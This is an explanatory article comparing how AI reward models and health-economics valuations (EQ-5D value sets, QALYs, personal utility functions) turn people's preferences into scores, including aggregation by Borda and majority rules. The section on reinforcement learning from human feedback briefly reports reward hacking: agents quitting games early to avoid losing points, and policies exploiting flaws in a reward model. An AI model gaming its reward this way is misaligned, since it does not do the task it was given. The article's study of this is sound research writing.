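# Individual and aggregated preference models for training AI reward models

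## How reward models and health valuations turn preferences into scores

A reward model is a trained function that gives a numerical score to an AI system's output. Language model developers fit a reward model to human judgments and then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly, so the reward model largely determines what kind of answer users get. The people who judge often disagree, for example about whether a complete answer is worth reading at length or a three-sentence answer is better even if it misses something. A developer can fit an individual reward model, whose scores depend on whose preferences it represents, or a pooled reward model, which is a single model fit to everybody's judgments without recording who gave which.

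Health economists have worked on a similar problem for decades. A drug that relieves symptoms but causes side effects is worth more to some patients than to others, but a public health system still has to decide whether to pay for it. Health technology assessment (HTA), which evaluates treatments to advise a health system on what to provide or pay for, usually relies on one table of values for the whole population. Health economics and reward modelling both collect choices from a sample of people, fit a statistical model to them, and use the resulting scores.

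### From comparisons to a trained language model

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Traditionally a designer writes the rule that assigns the reward, but for many tasks nobody can write that rule well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes cases where a program collected reward without doing the job, such as game-playing agents that quit early to avoid losing points. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the hand-written rule with a learned reward model. It grew out of research from 2011 on learning from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours.

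For language models, the process has three stages, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes in statistical terms. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers that people wrote. They then collect comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Comparing answers is easier than writing an ideal one, especially for qualities like tone or harmlessness that have no single correct version. The paper gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president was, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and advised checking a current source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was more up to date but also longer and more cautious. The label does not record which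 of these qualities led to the choice.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

An answer with a score of 2 should beat an answer with a score of 1 in about 73 per cent of comparisons. A gap of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a gap of 0 gives 50. Scores of 102 and 101 also imply 73 per cent because only the gap matters, so a reward score has no natural zero and means nothing by itself. Engineers fit the reward model by searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice, they take a pretrained language model, replace its final output layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole network on batches of comparisons. The trained model can then score answers that no rater has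 seen.

That 73 per cent could mean that one rater, shown the same pair a hundred times, would waver and pick A 73 times. It could also mean that 73 raters in a hundred firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. The formula fits both cases equally well. Standard practice leans towards the first reading. It treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026).

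In the last stage, developers use the reward model to train the policy, the rule by which the language model picks its outputs. Training aims to raise the expected score, minus a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model of the first stage. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy trained only to maximise its scores can exploit its flaws. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the score and β sets how strongly training favours higher scores. Suppose the old policy produced two answers equally often, and their scores are one point apart. At β = 1 the new policy gives the better-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time, which happens to match the split among raters. At β = 5 the odds are 148 to 1, so a modest preference among raters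 can become near-uniform behaviour in the finished system.

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. But Kaufmann and colleagues point out that developers can test a separate reward model in isolation before using it to train a policy.

### From a questionnaire to a funding decision

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to use. Its preferred measure of adult quality of life is the EQ-5D, a questionnaire on which people report problems in mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version has five levels for each of these five dimensions, which makes 3,125 possible combinations, called health states. A separate value set gives each state a number. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set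 modular update* (2026) explains that 0 stands for dead and 1 for perfect health.

*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 1,200 adults, a representative sample of the UK population. Interviewers used time trade-off questions, which ask how many years of life a person would give up to avoid impaired health. Someone who considers ten years in a given state as good as seven in full health values that state at 0.7. Each participant valued ten states, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a plain-language summary from the health economics society ISPOR. The interviews covered 102 states in total, and a regression model estimated values for the remaining three thousand or so. A value set thus extends a limited number of judgments to cases nobody judged, much as a reward model does. The UK values range from −0.567 to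 1, with negative values for states that the public on average considers worse than being dead.

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is time spent in a health state multiplied by the value of that state. Suppose patients on an existing treatment live four years in a state worth 0.6, and patients on a new drug live five years in a state worth 0.7. Ignoring the discounting of future years, the existing treatment yields 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 QALYs and the new drug 5 × 0.7 = 3.5, a gain of 1.1. If the new drug costs £33,000 more per patient, each extra QALY costs £30,000, a figure economists call the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. Since April 2026 NICE has used a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained in its technology appraisals, so this drug would fall in the middle of the range. For severe conditions, a committee can multiply the QALY gain by 1.2 or 1.7, and the smaller multiplier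 would reduce this drug's cost per QALY to £25,000. The committees also consider factors other than cost per QALY.

The UK's switch to a new value set shows how much the choice of values can affect cost-effectiveness results. The older three-level version of EQ-5D used values from interviews in 1993. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, took 39 past NICE decisions and converted the quality-of-life values to the new scale, changing nothing else in the economic models. The cost per QALY fell by an average of 11.1 per cent for 17 decisions on cancer treatments. It rose by 61.4 per cent for 11 decisions on treatments for other conditions that improved life without prolonging it. The new values are higher and closer together, so an extra year in poor health counts for more and an improvement from poor to better health counts for less. Part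 of the shift also comes from differences in how people fill in the two questionnaires, rather than from the public's valuations. NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new value set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association.

A health value set has fixed points at 0 and 1, which give economists a basis for averaging one person's 0.7 with another person's 0.4. They must still assume that the numbers mean the same thing for both people, which Schneider (2021), in *Social tariffs and democratic choice*, counts among the strong assumptions on which the QALY rests. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed points, so anyone adding up scores from two people's separate reward models needs a common scale from another source.

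### Three choices that are easy to run together

Complaints that a system "ignores people's preferences" can refer to quite different design decisions.

One decision is whose preferences to ask about. NICE requires value sets based on a representative sample of the UK public, although patients will be the ones taking the drug. According to Schneider, this is because the money is public and society's preferences should guide its use. Reward models raise a similar question about how the raters relate to the eventual users, since the model has to extend a small group's judgments to everyone else. Another decision is how to word the question. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, a commentary from the Office of Health Economics, notes that value-set interviews ask people about their own health, whereas studies of priority-setting ask how the health system should spend its resources.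 The answers can differ. Many people who consider end-of-life care from society's point of view would put quality of life ahead of survival, yet the new value set tends to favour treatments that extend life.

A separate decision is whether to keep the differences between people or merge them. Schneider writes the value of a health state as t(h) = f(p₁(h), p₂(h), …, pₙ(h)), where each p is one person's valuation and f is the aggregation rule. In a pooled reward model, merging starts when the developer drops the raters' identities from the data, after which no later step can recover who wanted what. Merging does little harm if the differences are mistakes, because mistakes tend to cancel out. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that most differences in language model preference datasets are not mistakes. It sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories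 and traced most disagreements to factors such as underspecified tasks and response style. Schneider takes the same view of health states, because he thinks they have no objectively true value that people could be wrong about. Such differences are called preference heterogeneity, and averaging them does not remove an error.

The remaining decision is whose valuation to apply to a given person. Under a value set, the population's valuations determine how much a change in a patient's health is worth, and the patient's own valuations are not used. Schneider concludes that a health system that maximises QALYs is not maximising health as its patients themselves value it.

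These decisions can be combined in any way. A clinic could survey only its own patients, merge their answers, and apply the result to all future patients. A developer could fit a separate reward model to each of a thousand raters, then use the average of those models for all users. A funding body could keep each citizen's valuation separate until a vote, then apply the outcome to everyone. So fixing one problem may not fix the others. For example, recruiting more diverse raters changes whose preferences go into a pooled reward model, but the model still gives every user the same scores.

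### Four meanings of "one rater's valuation"

People sometimes describe a merged model as if it held the opinion of a single rater. This can mean at least four things, which can be told apart in a case where a hundred people compare a long answer with a short one and seventy prefer the long one.

If the developer asks only one person, the valuation is a real rater's preference, but it has a 30 per cent chance of being the minority one. If the developer asks all hundred and keeps only the winner, the result is a majority label, "long answer preferred", which is the same as it would be after a vote of 100 to 0. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems use majority labels and discard the split as noise.

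A pooled statistical fit keeps all hundred judgments. The Bradley-Terry formula scores the long answer higher by the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85 points. The minority's judgments affect the size of that gap, although perhaps nobody in the group values the two answers that way. Under ideal conditions, such a fit ranks many possible answers in the same order as a known voting rule.

Calculating a population mean requires numbers from each person as well as choices. Suppose the seventy each value the long answer 1 point above the short one, while the thirty each value the short answer 5 points above the long one. The short answer then has the higher mean, by 0.8 points. The hundred comparisons don't show this, because a mild preference and a strong one produce the same label. Health value sets are generally population means. Schneider notes that, with few exceptions, valuation studies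 have used the arithmetic mean, which some have criticised.

### Two drugs and two groups of patients

An invented example will serve for comparing these methods. Drug A scores 80 out of 100 on symptom relief and 30 on freedom from side-effects. Drug B scores 50 on relief and 70 on freedom from side-effects. Everyone accepts these scores. Patients differ only in their preference weights, the importance they give to one outcome relative to the other. A patient who puts weight w on relief puts the remaining 1 − w on freedom from side-effects, so that

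value of A = 80w + 30(1 − w) = 30 + 50w

value of B = 50w + 70(1 − w) = 70 − 20w

| Share of patients | Weight on relief | Value of drug A | Value of drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.65 | 62.5 | 57 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 40 | 66 |

The larger group does better with A and the smaller group with B. The two drugs have equal value when 70w = 40, at a weight of 4/7, or about 0.57. Above that weight a patient should take A, and below it B. The larger group's weight is only 0.08 above this threshold, so a fairly small measurement error could send the group to the wrong drug, with a modest loss of 5.5 points. The smaller group would lose 26 points with the wrong drug, but its weight is 0.37 below the threshold, so only a gross error would misplace it. The calculation also depends on people trading the two outcomes at a constant rate, so that ten points of relief are worth as much to someone in severe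 pain as to someone nearly well, which may not be true of real patients.

The same figures apply to a choice between two answers from a language model. Answer A scores 80 for thoroughness and 30 for brevity, and answer B scores 50 and 70. Users who put a weight of 0.65 on thoroughness prefer A, and users who put a weight of 0.2 on it prefer B. The case is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues found that response style is a leading source of disagreement.

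The parallel is loose because a patient's dislike of nausea is likely to persist from one prescription to the next, while the same user may want every detail about a tax rule but a single line about a shop's opening hours. Some apparent differences between raters arise only because the prompt doesn't specify how long the answer should be. Raters also choose between whole answers rather than reporting weights such as 0.65 or 0.2. In the South African example, accuracy, length and caution all favoured the same answer.

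## Eliciting how a person trades benefits against side-effects

Patients do not know what numerical weight, such as 0.65, they put on symptom relief, so researchers have to work it out from answers to easier questions. In decompositional methods, people judge whole options, such as a drug with all its effects, and researchers infer from the judgments how much each effect counted. In compositional methods, people say how important each effect is separately, and researchers add up the answers. Schneider, van Hout and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool* that health economists have mostly used decompositional methods. These methods get so little information from each participant that a study needs hundreds or thousands of people.

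### Choosing between whole options

In a pairwise comparison, a patient who picks drug A in the two-drug example reveals only that their weight on relief is above 0.57, the point where the drugs are equally good. A second comparison narrows the range. Suppose a third drug scores 70 on relief and 55 on freedom from side-effects, which makes it better than drug A for anyone whose weight on relief is below 0.71. A patient who prefers drug A to drug B, but the third drug to drug A, has a weight between 0.57 and 0.71. This reasoning assumes that the patient cares about only these two outcomes, and one careless answer would put the patient in the wrong range.

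A single choice also doesn't show how strong the preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that a Bradley-Terry model fit to many choices can still recover some of this information, but only if people with strong preferences answer more consistently than people with weak ones.

A discrete choice experiment uses many such comparisons, planned in advance. Each option is a list of levels on fixed attributes, such as moderate pain and nausea two days a week. The researcher varies the levels so that no two attributes always change together, then fits a regression that gives each level a weight. Doubling every weight has the same effect on the predicted choices as halving the random noise in the answers, so the regression can determine only the ratios between weights. The results also have no fixed zero unless some options include death or different lengths of life.

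One person rarely answers enough questions to fit a regression to their answers alone. The EQ-5D needs 20 weights, one for each step in severity on each of its five dimensions. In *Scale and rate heterogeneity in the EQ-5D-5L valuation*, Jumamyradov, Craig and Jakubczyk (2024) had 20 choices from each respondent, which they considered too few even to estimate how noisy each person's answers were.

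### Indifferent populations and divided ones

A 50 to 50 split between a long answer and a short one is as ambiguous as the 73 per cent split discussed earlier. Users may not care and choose at random, or half may firmly prefer the long answer and half the short one. A single style for everyone would make no difference to indifferent users but would fail half of a divided population. Halpern and colleagues survey two recent results showing that one comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases, even when the researcher assumes a simple linear form for everyone's preferences.

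Asking the same people again does separate them. Coin-tossers will contradict themselves half the time, and people with firm preferences never will. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a formula:

persistent disagreement = 2 × (disagreement rate between different people − disagreement rate of one person asked twice)

The coin-tossers score 2 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 and the divided population scores 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1. A third possibility is that people consider the answers equally good or impossible to compare, but the form requires them to pick one. Adding a "no preference" button can distinguish this from ordinary noise, while repeating the question cannot.

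Saravanan and Salla's team then simulated questions that called for three different responses: averaging out the noise, personalising the answer, or asking the user for more information. A rule given only one anonymous choice per person did little better than guessing. Only repeated questions combined with a "no preference" option reliably identified the right response in all three cases. The simulated data followed the paper's own assumptions, including that a person's second answer does not depend on the first. A real rater who remembers the first answer and sticks to it would appear to have a firmer preference than they really do.

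The two comparisons need not be identical. In the linear models that Halpern and colleagues describe, each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of the answers. Under what they call mild structural conditions, a researcher can then learn how common each type of preference is from two comparisons per person. For example, the researcher can see whether people who want detail about tax also want detail about cooking. But two answers are too few to say with confidence which type a particular person belongs to.

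Best-of-three questions are another way to get more information from each person. The person picks a favourite from three options, which shows that they prefer it to both of the others, but not how they rank those two. Suppose half the users rank a long answer first, a medium one second and a short one last, and the other half have the reverse order. Every pair of answers splits these users 50 to 50, as it would if they chose at random. When asked for a favourite of the three, however, half choose the long answer and half choose the short one, whereas users choosing at random would pick each answer a third of the time.

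The same survey shows that best-of-three questions can identify essentially the whole pattern of preferences, again under structural conditions. These conditions matter because if all six possible rankings were equally common and everyone held theirs firmly, the favourites would also split into thirds, and the answers to a single question per person would again look random.

Response times might add information without extra questions. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person gathers noisy impressions of two options until the evidence for one is strong enough. If v is the strength of the preference and b is how much evidence the person needs before answering, the probability of choosing the preferred option follows the Bradley-Terry formula with a score gap of 2bv. The model also predicts that people answer faster when their preference is stronger. With b at 1, raising v from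 0.5 to 2 raises the probability from 73 to 98 per cent and cuts the average response time roughly in half. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to datasets in which every comparison may come from a different anonymous rater, so nobody can be asked twice. But in practice, a slow response may come from a cautious rater or a long text rather than a weak preference.

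### Giving up years or risking death

Time trade-off, the method behind the UK value set, produces a number rather than a choice. The number is how many healthy years a person considers as good as ten years in a health state, divided by ten. This calculation doesn't work when the person would rather die at once than spend ten years in the state.

A common solution is to put ten healthy years before the ten years in the state. If the person considers this as good as six healthy years followed by death, then 10 + 10v = 6, and the value v is −0.4. The lowest possible answer is zero healthy years, which gives −1, so people who consider the state even worse cannot say so. An older version of the task compares immediate death with some time in the state followed by good health for the rest of ten years. A person who sees no difference between death and two years in the state followed by eight healthy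 years gives the state a value of −8/2 = −4. If only three months in the state cancel out the healthy years, the value is −39. Researchers have usually compressed such values so that a few people do not dominate the average.

The answers also mix people's views of the state with their attitude to time. A person might consider a year in the state worth 0.8 of a healthy year, but care only half as much about years six to ten as about the first five. Ten years in the state are then worth 0.8 × (5 + 0.5 × 5) = 6. Seven healthy years are also worth 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so the interviewer records a value of 7/10 = 0.7 instead of 0.8.

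The standard gamble uses risk instead of time. The person compares living in the state for certain with a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise causes immediate death. The value of the state is the p at which the person finds the two options equally good. Someone who would accept a 10 per cent risk of death, but no more, gives the state a value of 0.9. A cautious person demands a higher p, and so seems to mind the state less than a risk-taker who dislikes it just as much. Both methods value a whole state at once, so to find out how a person weighs pain against nausea, the researcher has to ask about several states and compare the answers.

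Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018) note in *A new method for valuing health* that health values differ considerably between methods. Schneider and colleagues say there is no gold standard to settle which is right.

### Asking for the weights directly

In swing weighting, people compare improvements. For the two drugs, they would say how many points going from the worst to the best level of side-effects is worth if the same change in symptom relief is worth 100. A person who answers 54 has a weight on relief of 100/154, or 0.65. An answer of 75 would give a weight of 100/175, or 0.57, and the two drugs would tie. So a patient who answers 54 today and 80 next week would get drug A first and then drug B.

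Direct questions are quick and can produce a full set of weights for one person. Their main weakness is that the researcher has to decide beforehand how to combine the parts, usually by adding them up. Some economists also doubt that points on a scale reveal preferences at all, because the person never has to give anything up.

Devlin and colleagues built a complete method that uses direct questions to estimate a personal utility function, which is one person's values for all the health states. In December 2015, four interviewers visited 76 adults at home in the south of England. The interviews averaged 46 minutes and used a simplified EQ-5D with five dimensions and three levels per dimension, which gives 243 states.

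Respondents first described their current health and the worst health they had ever experienced. They then ranked the five health dimensions by how much they wanted to avoid problems in each. Next, they considered an improvement from extreme problems to none in each dimension, gave the most valuable improvement 100 points, and rated the other four against it. For each dimension, they also divided 100 points between going from extreme to moderate problems and going from moderate problems to none. These answers are enough to rank all 243 health states for that person. Respondents also made two choices between pairs of states to check the ranking.

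The interviewer then found where death belongs in the ranking, first asking whether the respondent would prefer ten years in the worst state or immediate death. If the respondent chose death, the next question was about the state in the middle of the ranking, and each later question halved the remaining range. Five choices narrowed the position of death to within about 16 states. The last two questions tested whether the value of an improvement depends on the person's other health problems.

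Eighteen of the 76 respondents preferred every state to death, and the method could not place their values on the scale from dead to full health. Another respondent placed death so close to full health that the worst state came out at −31, and the researchers left this person out of the average. In the last task, about three-quarters of respondents thought an improvement was better when the person had no other problems. This counts against adding up separate losses, although some respondents may have chosen the better final state rather than the bigger improvement.

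### Elicitation by dialogue

In Devlin and colleagues' pilot, interviewers showed respondents charts of their own answers, discussed ratings that contradicted the earlier ranking, and invited them to change their minds. This gives people a chance to correct misunderstandings, but it makes the result depend on the interviewer. One of the four interviewers never pressed the button that tailored the later tasks to each respondent, so the researchers could not use that interviewer's data for the value set.

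A language model can ask the questions instead. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had models interview users about subjects including content recommendation and moral judgments. The models asked open questions or made up borderline cases. The users' answers were often more informative than instructions they wrote or examples they labelled without the interview, and the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. This helps if a user had overlooked something important, but the interviewer then partly determines which considerations count. The interview also produces text rather than weights, so a person or a program still has to convert it into a score.

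### The online version and its first 50 participants

Schneider and colleagues turned the interview into an online survey called OPUF, for the five-level EQ-5D. Participants rate, from 100 to 0, how much health a person with slight, moderate or severe problems has left. The same ratings apply to all five dimensions. Participants then rank the dimensions and weight them with sliders. They also choose between health states in three pairs, as a test of the result. A series of up to six choices identifies the state they consider about as bad as being dead. Participants who prefer even the worst state to death place that state on a scale between death and full health, so the survey can also produce values for people like the 18 for whom the interviews could not.

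Suppose a participant gives 100 points to pain, 50 each to mobility and anxiety, and 25 each to self-care and usual activities. Dividing by the total of 250 gives weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The participant says that someone with moderate problems has half their health left, so moderate problems on a dimension mean a loss of half its weight. Extreme pain with moderate problems on everything else is therefore a loss of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If the participant considers this state equal to death, dividing every loss by 0.7 puts death at 0. Extreme pain alone then has a value of 1 − 0.4/0.7 = 0.43, and the worst state has a value of 1 − 1/0.7 = −0.43. If the participant had instead equated death with a milder state, with a loss of only 0.35, every loss would double and the worst state would have a value of −1.86.

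The pilot recruited 50 people in the UK through an online research platform. They were mostly young and well educated, and took about seven minutes on average. Their personal values varied widely:

| Loss from the most severe level | Lowest | Middle half of participants | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0 | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.28 | 1.55 |
| Self-care | 0 | 0.17 to 0.31 | 0.25 | 2.07 |
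| Usual activities | 0 | 0.13 to 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0 | 0.17 to 0.34 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0 | 0.12 to 0.26 | 0.21 | 1.09 |

The value of the worst state ranged from 0.7 to −3.2. Part of this spread comes from where people placed death, which stretches or compresses all of a person's values, and part from differences in how they ranked the states. The personal functions correctly predicted 120 of the 150 test choices (80 per cent), compared with the half expected from guessing. Errors were more common when the function gave the two states similar values, with 26 per cent of predictions wrong at a difference of 0.1 and 10 per cent at 0.3.

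### Two groups in South Africa

Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Derivation of a South African tariff for the EQ-5D-5L*, tried the method in Gauteng province with interviewers on hand to help. In a pilot with 20 people, 14 rated a more severe level of some health problem as better than a milder one. The team changed the wording and retrained the interviewers, who then asked people to confirm or explain such answers. These changes made illogical answers much less common. Most of those that remained were collected by one inexperienced interviewer, whom the team removed.

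The main study surveyed 61 people in English, Afrikaans, Zulu and Tswana. The analysis covered 60 of them, because one rated death as equal to full health, which makes the calculation divide by zero. One group of respondents valued nearly all health states between 0.5 and 1, while the other spread them from about 0.5 down to −1, the lowest value that the analysis allowed. The average fell between the two groups and closely matched only one respondent. The researchers' decision to limit extreme negative values to −1 raised the average for the worst state from −1.6 (much worse than death) to 0.05 (slightly better than death).

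Earlier OPUF studies in Europe did not find two such groups. The difference may reflect real disagreement about death, or it may come from misunderstandings or from people using a simple rule to get through a hard task. Tswana speakers gave noticeably different values from the others, but they also used a different translation, and the subgroups were small. Asking the same people again would have helped decide between these explanations.

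### Asking the same people two weeks later

A German study, *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* (Moolla, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), gave the survey to the same people twice in March 2023, two weeks apart. It used a newer questionnaire with nine dimensions, including loneliness and exhaustion. The final analysis included 220 of the 330 people who took the first survey: 73 from the general population and 147 patients with diabetes or rheumatic disease.

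Only 42 per cent of people chose the same dimension as most important both times. The researchers measured the agreement of numerical answers with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when everyone repeats their answers exactly and about 0 when a person's two answers are no more alike than answers from two different people. Agreement on the importance weights was poor for five of the nine dimensions and moderate for the other four. The correlation was 0.12 for the factor that anchors each person's values to death. When the researchers ranked all possible health states by each person's two sets of answers, the correlation between the rankings was 0.26. These figures may overstate how consistent people were, because the analysis left out those who gave several illogical answers.

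The group averages hardly changed. The average loss in value for a given health problem was 0.08 in both surveys, and the individual losses changed by only 0.004 on average. Because random errors in opposite directions cancel out across 220 people, a stable average is good evidence for a population value set, but it does not show that the differences between the personal functions are real.

Simple choices were much more stable than weights. When asked whether the worst state or death was preferable, 83 per cent of participants gave the same answer both times. The study reports a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.64. These two figures imply that two randomly chosen participants would disagree about 48 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for one participant asked twice. By the reasoning of Saravanan and colleagues, almost two-thirds of the disagreement between people on this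 question was persistent.

Moolla and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which other methods look more reliable than OPUF. Kappas for discrete choice experiments ranged from 0.49 to 0.78, and time trade-off had an intraclass correlation of 0.84. The comparison is not quite fair, since those studies used different questionnaires and tested whole judgments rather than their components. The nine dimensions, the lack of an interviewer and real changes in patients' symptoms could all have made the German answers less stable.

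### Do people have these preferences before anyone asks?

Devlin and colleagues argue that people often construct a preference while answering a valuation question, especially about health states they have never experienced, so the form of the question partly determines the answer. Most valuation methods instead assume that people already have stable preferences that a good question can reveal.

The development of OPUF provides some evidence for this. In an early version, the rating scale started at preset values, and 26 of 50 testers left the rating for moderate problems at its starting value of 50. In another early test, 19 of 50 people chose directly between the worst health state and death, then reversed their preference in a time trade-off question. Testers were also reluctant to choose an option labelled "immediate death" because it made them think about the process of dying, so the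 final version says "being dead".

OPUF predicted 80 per cent of choices, and a much higher score may not be achievable, because people in one of the earlier studies of discrete choice experiments repeated their own choices only about 80 per cent of the time. This result does not answer the objection, however, because OPUF's predictions and the choices that tested them came from the same seven-minute session. People could construct a consistent set of values in one sitting and a different set two weeks later, which would fit the German results.

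Moral choices can change too. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated the same questions across ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the decision was difficult or took longer. This is similar to the 17 per cent who changed their minds about death and the worst health state. The objection is therefore strongest for precise weights, because simple choices are more stable. But a developer who records each choice once will still store a fair number of answers the person would not repeat.

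One response is to ask each question more than once. If a person answers according to their underlying preference 90 per cent of the time, two independent answers will conflict 18 per cent of the time, close to the rates in these studies. The majority of three independent answers would match the preference 97 per cent of the time. For weights, the average of several answers is more reliable than a single answer. But repetition reduces only random errors. If a preset slider pulls everyone's answers towards 50, averaging them won't correct the bias.

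Another response is to help people think before they answer, as in the home interviews. This can correct misunderstandings, as the South African team's prompts appear to have done. But asking "Is that right?" can also push people towards the answer the interviewer expects. Devlin and colleagues interviewed each person only once in their pilot, so it cannot show whether reflection produces lasting preferences.

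Researchers can also model the noise in people's answers. Jumamyradov and colleagues analysed choices by 1,229 people from a 2016 US survey, and let respondents differ in how consistently they answered and how much they discounted future years. With these differences included, only 2 of the 20 steps in severity had no statistically clear effect, down from 6. The estimated value of the worst state also rose from −0.55 to −0.19, so a model that treats everyone as equally consistent and equally patient can get even the population's values badly wrong. The study's model still assumes that everyone has the same underlying health values. To estimate each person's values as well as their noise, researchers would need more answers from each person.

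## What a reward model trained on pooled comparisons maximises

A single rater rarely answers enough questions to train a separate reward model, so developers usually pool everyone's comparisons. When raters disagree, a model trained on the pooled data may not rank answers by their average value to the raters, and it can rank one answer above another that most raters prefer. Under ideal conditions, it ranks answers by Borda score, the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative.

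### Why the fit follows the Borda score

The ideal conditions are unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each answer any score at all. Suppose an engineer, looking for the scores that best explain the recorded choices, raises the score of one answer slightly. The comparisons that this answer won become more probable under the model, and those it lost become less probable. The effect of each win is proportional to the predicted chance of losing, and the effect of each loss to the predicted chance of winning. The effects balance when the model predicts as many wins for the answer as the data contain. At the best fit, therefore, every answer y satisfies

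average over opponents z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = average over opponents z of P(y preferred to z)

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side rises with the fitted score r(y), because a higher r(y) raises y's predicted chance of winning against each opponent. So an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher fitted score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

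Suppose 55 per cent of raters rank three answers in the order A, C, B, the other 45 per cent rank them C, B, A, and every pair of answers is compared equally often.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0 | 0.225 | −0.99 |
| C | 0.45 | 1 | – | 0.725 | 0.53 |

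Although a majority prefers A to C, C ranks first because everyone prefers it to B, while 45 per cent put A last. The fitted scores imply that C beats A in 63 per cent of comparisons, when the true figure is 45, and beats B in 82 per cent, when the true figure is 100. The two errors cancel in C's average win rate. Training can then magnify C's lead over A. If the old policy produced A and C equally often, training at β = 5 would make C about 14 times as likely as A.

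No set of scores could reproduce all three percentages in this example. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the fitted scores then match the true percentages as closely as possible, with more weight given to pairs that appear more often in the data. The ranking therefore depends partly on which answers the developer chose to compare.

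### Majority labels give a different winner

If a developer instead trains on majority labels, and the labels reflect the majority of the whole population, the reward model ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the example, A wins two of these votes, C wins one and B wins none, so A comes first.

Labels from small panels only partly remove the split. A majority of three randomly chosen raters would prefer A to C about 57 per cent of the time. A model fitted to such labels would still rank C first, and A would overtake it only at roughly 20 raters per pair. So a developer who increases the number of raters per pair may change the aggregation rule as well as reduce the noise.

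### Noise determines how much intensity counts

In the two-drug example, 60 per cent of patients value drug A 5.5 points above drug B, and 40 per cent value drug B 26 points above drug A. Drug B has the higher mean value, 60.6 against 53.5. With only two options, an option's Borda score is the share of choices in its favour. If every patient chose the drug that was better for them, without error, drug A would have the higher Borda score, at 60 per cent.

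Real choices contain some error. Suppose a patient who values drug A above drug B by d points chooses A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d/s)), where s measures the noise. When d equals s, the patient has a 73 per cent chance of choosing A.

| Noise s | Larger group choosing A | Smaller group choosing A | All patients choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
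| 100 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

The pooled data favour drug A at s = 1 and drug B at s = 5, switching at about s = 3.4, although nobody's values have changed. Noise makes the larger group err often because its preference is mild, while the smaller group's strong preference still shows in nearly every choice. When s is very large, the share choosing A is close to 0.5 plus the mean difference in value divided by 4s, so the drug with the higher mean value wins. The margin is then small, and a developer would need many comparisons to detect it. Training raters to choose more carefully can move the result away from the drug with the higher mean value and towards the one most raters prefer.

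### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought the Borda result into research on language models. The paper uses the term hidden context for anything that influences a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model, such as the rater's identity, a lapse of attention, or the instructions given to a particular group of raters.

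Their example is a chatbot that helps American school students apply to university. The company asks its users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a federal programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. On average the information would still do more good than harm, because it barely inconveniences the majority and greatly helps the rest.

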